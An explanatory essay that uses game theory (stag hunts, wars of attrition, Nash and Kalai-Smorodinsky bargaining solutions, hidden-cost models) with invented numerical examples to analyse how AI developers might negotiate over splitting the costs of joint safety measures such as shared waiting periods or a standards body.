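# Bargaining over who pays for joint AI safety measures

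## What AI developers would have to agree on, and how the costs can be split

A joint safety measure is a precaution that several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) take together, such as a waiting period before any of them releases a new model, a common set of tests, or a standards body they all fund. The developers here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models and compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. These three were working on a standards body in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

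AI developers may fail to adopt any joint safety measure even when all of them would prefer some measure to none. The usual explanation is mistrust, since each developer has reason to fear that the others will cheat. But even if nobody would cheat afterwards, developers can fail to agree on which version of a measure to adopt, because most measures come in many versions that split the cost differently. These two failures look alike from outside because both end with no measure. Other causes can have the same result, such as disbelief in the risk or fear of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that harm their customers.

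### What a safety measure costs

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets tend to supply too little safety because whoever takes a precaution bears the cost of something that benefits everyone. A developer can hope to benefit from its rivals' precautions without paying for any of its own.

Delay is probably what developers would mind most about joint safety measures. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) reason that careful development takes more time and money than careless development, and that lost time hurts most where the first company to market keeps an advantage. That company may win customers who later find it costly to switch, or buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals. They concede that this advantage may turn out to be weak, since latecomers can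 build on the front-runner's research and enter a market they understand better. The cost of a week's delay is therefore uncertain, and two developers can estimate it very differently.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic acted alone, but a joint waiting period would impose the same kind of burden.

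A developer also loses revenue when it holds back a finished model or decides not to build a product that would have sold. Askell and her co-authors give the example of a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because the system might undermine civil liberties. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary otherwise sceptical of the company's motives.

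Safety tests also use chips that could otherwise train the next model, and safety work takes staff away from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work at the time of the delay. Outside evaluators, who check a developer's safety practices, may need to see much of what an employee sees, which takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets.

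A common body also needs money. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the American nuclear power industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private regulator that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) presents it as an example for AI. Membership fees are one obvious way to fund the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch by early 2027, described in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

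An arrangement is a specific version of a joint safety measure that specifies who does what and who bears which burden. A measure usually allows many arrangements. A standards body can charge every member the same fee or charge by revenue. A waiting period can be the same length for everyone, or it can apply only to models above some level of capability, in which case the leading developer waits first and perhaps alone. If the group adopts one company's existing tests as the common standard, that company has little to change, while the others have a lot.

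### An invented example with two developers

In a fictional example with invented numbers, developers A and B are about to release powerful new models that share a dangerous flaw. If their delays add up to 12 weeks, researchers have time to fix the flaw, and each developer gains $10 billion by avoiding an accident. If the total is any less, the flaw stays and neither gains anything. Each week of delay costs the developer that waits $1 billion. Only the total matters for safety, so A could wait all 12 weeks, B could, or they could share them.

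Suppose that A waits *a* weeks. B then waits the remaining 12 − *a*. Their gains are:

- A gains 10 − *a*
- B gains 10 − (12 − *a*), which is *a* − 2

| Weeks A waits | Weeks B waits | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

If A waits between 2 and 10 weeks, neither side is worse off than with no deal. If A waited only one week, B would wait 11 and lose 1, so B would refuse.

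The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, which here is zero for both. The surplus is the total gain from agreement over the disagreement point. Here it is 8 however the weeks of waiting are split, because every week that A avoids falls to B. A party's disagreement point affects what it will accept. If A could earn 3 without a deal, it would wait at most 7 weeks, and the surplus would shrink from 8 to 5.

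An arrangement is efficient if nobody can change it to make one party better off without making another worse off. If each developer waited seven weeks, the arrangement would be inefficient. They would wait 14 weeks in total when 12 are enough, and each would gain 3 when it could gain 4. All the splits in the table are efficient. The efficient arrangements form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. On a graph of A's gain against B's gain, the part of the frontier acceptable to both is a straight line from (8, 0) to (0, 8). Efficiency only rules out waste, so the split that gives A the entire surplus is as efficient as the even one.

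A and B have a bargaining problem because they both prefer several arrangements to having no arrangement, but rank them differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way and describes the competing arrangements as different ways of sharing a surplus.

Six weeks each may well be the right answer in this example, but it is obvious only because A and B are identical. Suppose that each week costs B 2 rather than 1. Six weeks each would then leave B 2 worse off than no deal. To give both the same gain, A would have to wait 8 weeks and B 4, and A could fairly object that it was waiting twice as long. Stastny and colleagues point out that an even split or a coin toss stands out as a natural solution when the parties' positions are symmetrical, but that reasonable principles can recommend different arrangements when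 they are not. Real developers differ in their revenue, their lead and their stock of chips, so their positions are probably not symmetrical.

### Doubt, cheating and conflict over terms

Suppose A and B have somehow settled on six weeks each. Each must now decide whether to go through with it. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B waits 6 weeks | B does not wait |
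|---|---|---|
| A waits 6 weeks | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| A does not wait | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to wait, A does best to wait as well, since it gets 4 by waiting and 0 by backing out. If A expects B to back out, A would lose 6 by waiting and gain nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither side wants to cheat, but each may back out because it doubts that the other will wait.

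Under Askell and colleagues' rule for such cases, a developer cooperates when the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of not cooperating. If A assigns probability *p* to B waiting, then waiting is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) to A. Backing out is worth 0, so A waits if *p* is above 0.6. Anything that raises *p* above 0.6, such as a public commitment by B, therefore leads A to wait.

Now add one feature. A developer that releases its model while the other waits also takes business worth 5 from it.

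| | B waits 6 weeks | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits 6 weeks | 4, 4 | −11, 5 |
| A does not wait | 5, −11 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by cheating, whether the other waits (5 rather than 4) or cheats (0 rather than −11), yet both would rather wait together than cheat together. Confidence that the other will wait no longer helps, because under the same rule A would wait only if *p* were above 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. The developers have to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine of more than 1 for a developer that breaks the deal while the other keeps it. That fine turns the table back into a stag hunt, in which a developer may still cheat if it doubts that the other will wait. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation later.

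In both tables, the six-week split is already settled. At an earlier stage, A and B are still choosing between two drafts of the agreement. Under draft 1, A waits 4 weeks and B waits 8, and draft 2 swaps these times. They have a deal only if both sign the same draft.

| | B signs draft 1 | B signs draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A signs draft 1 | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A signs draft 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

This game is traditionally called the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Once both developers have signed draft 1, neither gains by switching, because A would lose 6 and B would lose 2, so inspectors would find no violations. Even if A trusts B completely, they are no closer to a deal, because each has a reason to sign the draft it prefers and hope that the other gives in.

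The difference matters for remedies, because a change that eases one obstacle can leave another unchanged. Suppose new evidence of danger raises the benefit of the joint wait from 10 to 12 for each developer. In the stag hunt, A needs to be only 50% confident in B, down from 60%. But the range of splits that leave neither side worse off widens from 2–10 weeks for A to 0–12, and the surplus grows from 8 to 12. Both sides have more to lose if they fail to agree, which may well push them towards a deal, but they also have more to argue about.

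### Which of these earlier work on AI addressed

Writing on cooperation between AI developers has dealt mainly with doubt and cheating. Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the first two tables. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside means a larger gain when both cooperate (the 4), and low exposure means a smaller loss for a developer that waits alone (the −6 or −11). Low advantage means a smaller reward for cheating (the 5), and shared downside means a worse result when nobody cooperates (the zeros in the bottom corner). All five affect whether a developer will cooperate, assuming that what cooperation involves is already settled. How to divide the costs and gains comes up mostly in footnotes. According to one, a deal that is good in total but bad for one party becomes more likely if the parties can bargain to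 redistribute the gains. Another mentions agreements to share the economic winnings of the AI race.

The paper acknowledges that a choice between "cooperate" and "defect" is a simplification, and much of the later work kept it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, makes a binary choice one of the defining conditions of the coordination failures it finds in AI governance. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company picks "Safe" or "Unsafe" every round. Safe moves it forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, but Unsafe carries a growing risk of losing everything. No company can propose that a rival play Safe for longer than it does itself.

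*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low enough, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing (keeping level with safety knowledge), so there is no surplus to divide. If the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone).

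In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. Firms become tempted to cheat when they can hide their progress. Over a range of intermediate risks, pacing then remains an equilibrium only if each firm learns of the other's advances quickly enough.

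The model also divides the burden between the firms, though they never negotiate over it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader, if it slows down at all, gives up its entire lead. They also show that under some conditions other equilibria leave both firms better off than pacing does. So the firms may have more than one cooperative outcome to choose from, and the model does not cover how they would settle on one.

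A single negotiation can contain all three obstacles. Stastny and colleagues built a simple computer game that combines two of them. Two players earn the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one profits more from this than the other, and each can grab coins alone. This gives them a reason to defect and a reason to disagree about what cooperation would be fair. A and B could face all three obstacles in sequence. They would first haggle over whether A waits 4 weeks or 8, then each would need enough confidence in the other to begin, and during the wait each might be tempted to release early. The political scientist James Fearon argued that bargaining comes before enforcement, and this makes failed talks hard to interpret. If A and B never choose between the two drafts, nobody finds out whether either would have cheated.

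## Models in which everyone's costs are known

Developers A and B can fail to reach a deal even when each knows the other's costs exactly. In the running example, draft 1 has A wait 4 weeks and is worth 6 to A and 2 to B, while draft 2 has A wait 8 weeks and is worth 2 to A and 6 to B.

Suppose A and B each sign one draft without seeing the other's choice, and they get only one chance, so a mismatch leaves both with nothing. There are two equilibria in which they sign the same draft, and a third in which each picks at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the drafts. If B signs draft 2 with probability *q*, A can expect 6(1 − *q*) from signing draft 1 and 2*q* from signing draft 2. These are equal when *q* is 0.75. By the same calculation for B, A signs draft 1 with probability 0.75.

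The two parties reach a deal only if exactly one of them insists on its preferred draft, which happens 37.5% of the time. In the other 62.5% of cases they fail to agree, nearly always because both insist and occasionally because both give way. Each party's expected gain is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get for certain under the draft it likes less.

In such an equilibrium, the 75% is usually interpreted as the probability each side assigns to the other insisting, since no company would actually decide this at random.

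### Holding out

Real negotiators can try again after a mismatch. In a war of attrition, each side holds out for its favourite draft, hoping that the other gives in first. Suppose that A and B each lose 1 for every month without a deal, perhaps because customers delay buying until there is one.

At any moment, A can give in or hold out a little longer. Holding out for a short time d*t* costs A 1 × d*t*. If B gives in at a rate of *h* per month, B does so in that time with probability *h* × d*t*, and A then gets 6 instead of 2. The expected benefit of holding out is therefore 4*h* × d*t*. A would never give in if 4*h* were greater than 1 and would give in at once if it were less than 1, so A is willing to do either only if *h* is 1/4. By the same reasoning, A also gives in at a rate of 1/4 per month.

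The two rates add up to 1/2 per month, so the expected delay is 2 months. In general it is the stake (the difference between the better and the worse draft) divided by twice the monthly cost:

expected delay = (6 − 2) / (2 × 1) = 2 months

Over those two months, A and B each lose 2, or 4 together, half of their surplus of 8. Each can expect a net gain of 2, the same as if it had accepted the worse draft on the first day. In about one case in seven they hold out for more than four months, by which time they have used up the whole surplus. Even then neither has a reason to stop, because they can't recover the money already lost and the stake is still 4.

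The expected loss does not depend on the monthly cost of delay. If a month of delay cost each side 2 instead of 1, they would settle twice as fast and lose the same 4 on average. Outside pressure that raises the cost of delay would therefore bring the safety measure forward without saving the developers any money. Bringing the drafts closer together would bring the measure forward and also save them money. If the choice were between A waiting 5 weeks and 7, the stake would fall to 2, the expected delay to one month and the expected loss to 2.

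The two-month delay is only one of the possible equilibria. If both sides expect B never to give in, A does best to sign draft 2 immediately, and the reverse holds if both expect A never to give in. Rational parties in this model can therefore waste half of the surplus, but they won't necessarily do so.

One side might also end the standoff by committing first. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared this with negotiation among firms choosing a common technical standard. In a committee, the firms talk before any of them makes an irrevocable choice, while in the market one firm commits and the others may follow. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even when speed has value. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can also commit on their own, does better still.

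A might commit by setting a release date 4 weeks away that it cannot move. B would then have to wait 8 weeks or lose the deal. But if B makes the same commitment at the same time, their waits total only 8 weeks, and both have delayed without fixing the flaw.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combined the war of attrition with the problem of cheating. He argued that states face a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem in almost every attempt at cooperation, because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty and they have to pick one before they can enforce it. He was responding to scholars of international relations who sorted issues into those resembling the prisoner's dilemma, such as arms control, and those resembling the battle of the sexes, such as air traffic rules.

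His model therefore has two phases. Two states first hold out over two possible deals, as A and B do over their drafts. Once one gives in, they carry out the chosen deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can gain by cheating until the other notices. If either catches the other cheating, both stop cooperating for good.

Fearon worked out when a deal survives the second phase. Cooperation produces a total benefit of 1 per period, of which one party gets a share *z*. Cheating brings that party *a* per period until the other notices, and the collapse of cooperation costs it *c* per period. The discount rate *r* measures how quickly future gains lose value for the parties. The party keeps its word if

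*r* × (time needed to detect cheating) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

The deal is enforceable if this holds for both parties. With invented values of 1.5 for *a*, 0.5 for *c* and 10% a month for *r*, an even split is enforceable if each party would notice the other's cheating within 6.9 months. An uneven split needs better monitoring, because the party with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. If one party gets only a quarter of the benefit, the other has to notice its cheating within 4.7 months.

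The prospect of the second phase shapes the first. If neither deal would survive, the parties have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still go through the motions. If only one would survive, they have nothing to bargain over. They fight a war of attrition only when both deals are enforceable, and the expected delay is then

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are the first party's shares under the deal it prefers and the deal it likes less, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two parties' costs of going without cooperation. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one (compared with no deal) and the parties discount the future by 10% a year. The expected delay is one year, and they settle within the first year about 63% of the time. This is the slowest equilibrium, and in others they settle sooner.

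The discount rate appears in both formulas. Halving it doubles both the time that cheating can go unnoticed without wrecking the deal and the expected wait for a deal. The threat of retaliation matters more to parties that care more about the future, so earlier theorists expected them to cooperate more easily. Fearon argues that these parties also have more to gain by holding out, because whoever gets the better terms keeps them for longer.

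The running example shows the same effect without discounting. Suppose the draft that A and B sign governs two releases instead of one. The favoured side then gains 12 and the other 4, so the stake doubles to 8. Each side still loses 1 for every month without a deal. The expected delay becomes 8 / (2 × 1) = 4 months, and the expected loss is 8 out of a surplus of 16.

If Fearon is right, AI developers should find a single joint delay easier to negotiate than the rules of a permanent standards body. He suggests the same about international institutions, whose members may fight harder over the design the longer they expect the institution to last. Developers could try to lower the stakes by agreeing for one release at a time. But a shorter agreement also weakens the threat of future retaliation, and it hardly lowers the stakes if everyone expects the first split of costs to become the precedent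 for later ones.

In a larger group, a party that holds out risks being left out of a deal among the others, which gives it a reason to settle. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, when France and Germany threatened to go ahead together whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. The threat works only against a party that the others can do without. Among AI developers, the leader is probably the hardest to leave out, since its next release may be the one the others most want to delay.

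### The Cold War and trade talks as evidence

Fearon's main case is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s. The two governments raced even though they expected to deal with each other for decades, an expectation that should have made cooperation easier under the earlier theory.

The obvious explanation is that neither side could check what the other was doing, and Fearon accepts that this mattered. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Serious talks began only in the early 1960s, and they concerned a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. After satellites made it possible to count missiles, the disagreements in the talks that led to the 1972 arms control treaty were mainly about terms: how many missile defences each side could have and where, and which missiles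 would count.

Fearon argues, however, that inspection was not the main obstacle in the 1950s. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that its greater potential gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as the reasoning of a war of attrition, since Dulles wanted to bear the cost of the arms race until the Soviets gave in.

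The memo is good evidence of how one senior official thought, but it fits the model of known costs less well, because Dulles expected the Soviet side to tire first and Soviet leaders presumably did not. If both sides had known who would tire first, that side would have had little reason to hold out. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose work Fearon discusses, argues instead that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine. If so, there was no surplus to bargain over. Fearon answers that Dulles and President Eisenhower did see the race as costly, but he concedes that if the military chiefs could have blocked any deal, the decision to hold out is not needed to explain why none was reached.

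Trade talks give Fearon more support. In the Kennedy Round, which set tariffs for many countries, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress to make a deal expired. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had little effect. According to studies Fearon cites, negotiators in trade and economic policy talks argued a lot over who should give way and had little fear that the others would renege.

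Fearon warns that such cases overstate the importance of bargaining. Governments that expect cheating may never start serious talks, so a researcher who studies negotiations will mostly find cases in which cheating was manageable. To avoid this problem, Fearon looked at arms control as a whole over two decades instead of at particular talks, but that is still one case. His claim about the future rests on rougher comparisons. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would last, tend to drag on, while central banks that want to steady a currency for a few weeks agree quickly. These situations differ in many other ways, and he says he could not measure discount rates well enough for a proper test. He also names other causes of slow talks, including technical complexity, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home.

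### Offers and counteroffers

In the models so far, A and B can choose only between two drafts. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, they can propose any split, and the delay disappears. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, describes the set-up as two people dividing a cake. One proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they switch roles and try again, with no limit on the number of rounds.

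The only pressure to settle is impatience. Suppose that A has a discount factor of 0.9 per round, so that a gain in the next round is worth 90% as much to A as the same gain now. B is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. Let *x* be what A keeps of the surplus of 8 when A makes the offer, and *y* what B keeps when B makes it. A has to leave B as much as B could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, and has no reason to leave it more. The same goes for B's offers. This gives two equations:

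- 8 − *x* = 0.95*y*
- 8 − *y* = 0.9*x*

They have one solution, in which *x* is 2.76 and *y* is 5.52. If A makes the first offer, it proposes to keep 2.76 and leave B 5.24, so A waits 7.24 weeks and B waits 4.76. B accepts at once because refusing would get it 5.52 in the next round, which is worth only 5.24 now. If A tried to keep 3, B would refuse.

The less patient side gets much less. If A's discount factor were 0.95, A would keep 4.10 as first proposer instead of 2.76. Making the first offer matters less, since A would get 2.48 instead of 2.76 if B went first. A developer under pressure from investors, or one whose model will soon be out of date, might therefore accept most of the waiting for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its model is.

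Agreement is immediate because both sides can work out in advance how the talks would end, and delay shrinks what they divide. This result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI developers.

Rubinstein's model assumes that each side can offer any split. Fearon restricted his model to two deals partly because a government may need to win over ministries and interest groups before it can change its offer. A company may likewise need approval from its lawyers, board and main investors. If every new offer takes weeks to prepare, the talks resemble a war of attrition more than Rubinstein's quick exchange of offers. Rubinstein's model also assumes that each side knows how patient the other is. Without that knowledge, B cannot tell whether A's low offer is a bluff.

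Rubinstein's model also assumes that nothing else happens between offers. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the parties instead play another game with each other after every rejected offer, as rival firms keep competing while they negotiate. The parties still have complete information, but if they are patient, the game can have many equilibria, including some in which agreement is delayed.

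In one of their examples, the game between offers is a prisoner's dilemma. If both parties always defect in it, the first proposer gets the usual Rubinstein share, which is 53% if both have a discount factor of 0.9. In another equilibrium, the first proposer gets only 32%. Whenever the second party rejects an offer in this equilibrium, the first party cooperates in the next round of the prisoner's dilemma while the second defects. The first party loses 0.2 and the second gains 0.6, so the second can compensate the first in its next offer. This makes rejecting an offer more attractive to the second party, which can therefore demand a larger share.

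When several divisions are possible, the parties can also be slow to agree. Each may accept the delay because it expects that trying to end it would lead to the division it likes least. Busch and Wen point to earlier models of wage talks with the same result, in which a union can turn down an offer without going on strike. In some equilibria of those models, strikes occur before a settlement even though both sides know all the facts.

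Competition during the talks does not always cause delay. In Busch and Wen's second example, a party that cooperates while the other defects loses 1.1, and the other gains only 0.9. That gain is too small to make up the loss, so both always defect between offers, and the Rubinstein division is again the only equilibrium. What the developers can do to and for each other during the talks therefore matters as much as their patience. If A could give B something valuable during the talks at little loss to itself, such as access to spare chips, the model allows more outcomes than if they could only compete.

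Delay can also come from tough bargaining. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks break down. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the shares towards equality. In a version where a breakdown only delays agreement, the parties split the surplus exactly in half, but still after some delay.

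### Dividing the weeks by a rule

Few people would think it fair for one side to get a worse deal because it was in more of a hurry. A and B might avoid a contest of patience by agreeing on a division rule, which is a principle for splitting the costs or gains. When they are identical, most rules have each of them wait six weeks. Suppose instead that a week of waiting costs A 1.5 and B 1. If A waits *a* weeks, A gains 10 − 1.5*a* and B gains *a* − 2.

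| Rule | Weeks A waits | Weeks B waits | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weeks | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal cost | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 7.67 | 3.5 | 2.33 |
| Largest total gain | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

All four splits are efficient, and neither side loses under any of them. Equal weeks makes both companies wait the same length of time and is easy to check. Equal cost accounts for A's higher cost per week, and because both companies get the same benefit of 10, it also equalises their gains. The last rule gives B most of the waiting because each week costs B less, up to the point where B would walk away.

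The third rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. The mathematician John Nash did not start from an idea of equal shares. He asked what conditions a reasonable solution should meet when both parties are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. There are four:

- Efficiency: no other arrangement would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' possible gains mirror each other, they gain the same amount.
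- Independence of scale: measuring one party's gains in different units does not change the arrangement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some arrangement from a long list, they choose it from any shorter list that still includes it.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the arrangement with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point. In the example, they maximise (10 − 1.5*a*)(*a* − 2), which peaks at *a* = 4.33. The product there is 8.17, compared with 7.84 for equal cost and 4 for equal weeks. At *a* = 4.33, a small shift of waiting time from one side to the other raises one gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other.

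Nash defended the fourth condition with a thought experiment. If two people agree that a bargain would be fair, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain other bargains, since they would not have chosen those anyway. This promise should not change the result.

Others found this condition hard to accept. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), a philosophical article on what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice, argues against it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, had already replaced it with monotonicity, keeping efficiency, symmetry and independence of scale. Their four axioms also lead to a single solution. Monotonicity means that if B could now get at least as much as before at every level of A's gain, and A's best possible result is unchanged, B should not end up with less.

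Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the best arrangement for both gives A and B 7.5 each, and either could get at most 10 if the other got nothing. The Nash solution is 7.5 each. Now add an arrangement that gives A 10 and B 7, and let the parties use lotteries between arrangements, as Nash does. For any given gain to A, B can now get at least as much as before, but the Nash solution is now the new arrangement, which gives B 0.5 less.

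Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal the other would accept. When A's week costs 1.5, A could gain at most 7 and B at most 4.67. The rule gives each party half of its maximum, 3.5 for A and 2.33 for B, which is also the Nash solution. The two rules always give the same result when the frontier is a straight line between the parties' best results, as it is here.

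The two rules give different splits if something rules out one end of the range of possible agreements. Suppose a contract obliges A to release its model within five weeks, so that B can now gain at most 3. Nash's split, in which A waits 4.33 weeks, is still possible, so his rule keeps it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule takes account of B's lower maximum gain and cuts A's wait to 3.83 weeks, which gives A 4.26 and B 1.83. A can argue that B should accept less because the most B could gain has fallen. B can reply that A's wait under Nash's rule was already less than five weeks, so the limit should change nothing. Each argument rests on an axiom that serious theorists have defended.

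Something similar is true without the contract. B can defend equal weeks as equal treatment, but A can answer that each week costs it 50% more than it costs B. A can defend the Nash solution because it gives each side half of its best possible result, but B can answer that A would wait fewer weeks and still gain more money. A and B can work out mathematically which split follows from each principle, but not which principle to adopt. Choosing between the two rules is another battle of the sexes, like choosing between the two drafts.

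Arguing over which rule is fair can be costly too. If A holds out for the Nash solution and B for equal weeks, A's stake is 2.5 and B's is 1.67. If holding out costs each side 1 per month, the war of attrition lasts one month on average. The delay is shorter than before because these two rules are closer together than the original drafts, so an argument over fairness may at least narrow the range of terms in dispute.

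Payments between the parties would help more than any of the four rules. Nash showed that when the parties can pay each other and value money in the same way, his solution gives them equal profits. The cheapest way to get the 12 weeks is for B to wait all of them, in which case A would gain 10 and B would lose 2. If A then paid B 6, each would end up with 4, which is more than either would get under the Nash solution without payments.

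### Bargaining between AI firms in fine-tuning games

*Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) applies these rules to AI companies, though to sharing revenue rather than the cost of safety. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it to one field, such as medicine or law. The two first negotiate how to share the revenue. If they cannot agree, the product never reaches the market and neither earns anything. If they do agree, the general developer decides how much to invest in the AI model's performance, and the specialist then decides how much to improve it further.

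Here the split affects the size of the surplus, because a company with a small share has little reason to invest. A general developer that could dictate the terms might therefore still share the revenue. In the version of the model where costs rise with the square of the improvement, a general developer that pays twice as much as the specialist for the same improvement does best by keeping two-thirds of the revenue. A larger share would discourage the specialist too much.

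The rules can divide revenue very differently. When improvements are so expensive for the specialist that it makes almost none, the rule that maximises total profit gives the general developer all of the revenue. The Nash solution gives it 75%, and Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply 80% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and two-thirds under a rule that makes the worse-off party as well off as possible. The specialist can get up to a third of the revenue while adding almost nothing because it can refuse to bring the product to market.

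Laufer and colleagues call these solutions normative, meaning that they propose how firms should divide the revenue rather than describe how firms do. The two companies in their model need each other and do not compete. Rival developers negotiating over a waiting period can each sell a product without the other, so a threat to walk away would put less pressure on the other side than it does in the model.

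*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a related model in which a regulator can set minimum safety levels for the general developer, the specialist or both. A weak rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule, because the general developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference to reach the minimum. In one example with three specialists, this happens in two of the three fields, while rules for both kinds of company avoid it. In this model, who must do the safety work also affects how safe the product is, whereas in the example of A and B the flaw gets fixed however they divide the 12 weeks.

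## Models with hidden costs, weak promises and no side payments

A and B can waste time bargaining even when each knows what a deal is worth to the other. When they don't know this, they can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. The same can happen if they have no way to pay each other, if they make public promises they cannot take back, or if one of them expects to be stronger later.

### Costs that only one side knows

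Suppose a week of waiting costs A 1. It costs B either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only B knows which. As before, they need 12 weeks in total, and each gains 10 if they reach that total. A makes one final offer, which B can accept or refuse.

If A asks B to wait *b* weeks, A waits the other 12 − *b* and gains *b* − 2. B will wait up to 10 weeks if its weekly cost is 1, but only up to 5 if it is 2. A therefore has two offers worth considering:

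| A asks B for | B accepts | A's gain if B accepts | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | only if its weekly cost is 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 weeks | always | 3 | 3 |

A asks B to wait 10 weeks. Half the time B's cost is 2 and it refuses, although both would have gained if, for example, A had waited 8 weeks and B had waited 4. A made no mistake, because asking for 5 weeks would be better for A only if it put the chance that B's cost is low below 3 in 8.

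B cannot prevent this by telling A that its weekly cost is 2, because it would have reason to make the same claim if its cost were 1. If A believed the claim, a low-cost B would wait 5 weeks instead of 10 and gain 5 instead of nothing. B has the same incentive to exaggerate under division rules. If A and B agree to bear equal costs, for example, B waits 6 weeks when its weekly cost is 1 and 4 weeks when it is 2, so a low-cost B saves two weeks by exaggerating.

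In this example, a mediator could solve the problem by proposing that A wait 8 weeks and B wait 4, which B would always accept. But A would gain only 2, so it would rather make its own offer and risk B refusing.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could avoid such losses in general. They studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may value it more. They proved that no procedure always leads to a sale when the buyer values the object more, given these conditions:

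- Each side knows only its own valuation, and the two valuations are statistically independent.
- Each valuation can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so that a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Either side can walk away if it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts in money.

Unless a procedure rewards honesty, the seller will overstate its valuation and the buyer will understate its own. The rewards needed to keep both honest add up to more than the total gain from the sale.

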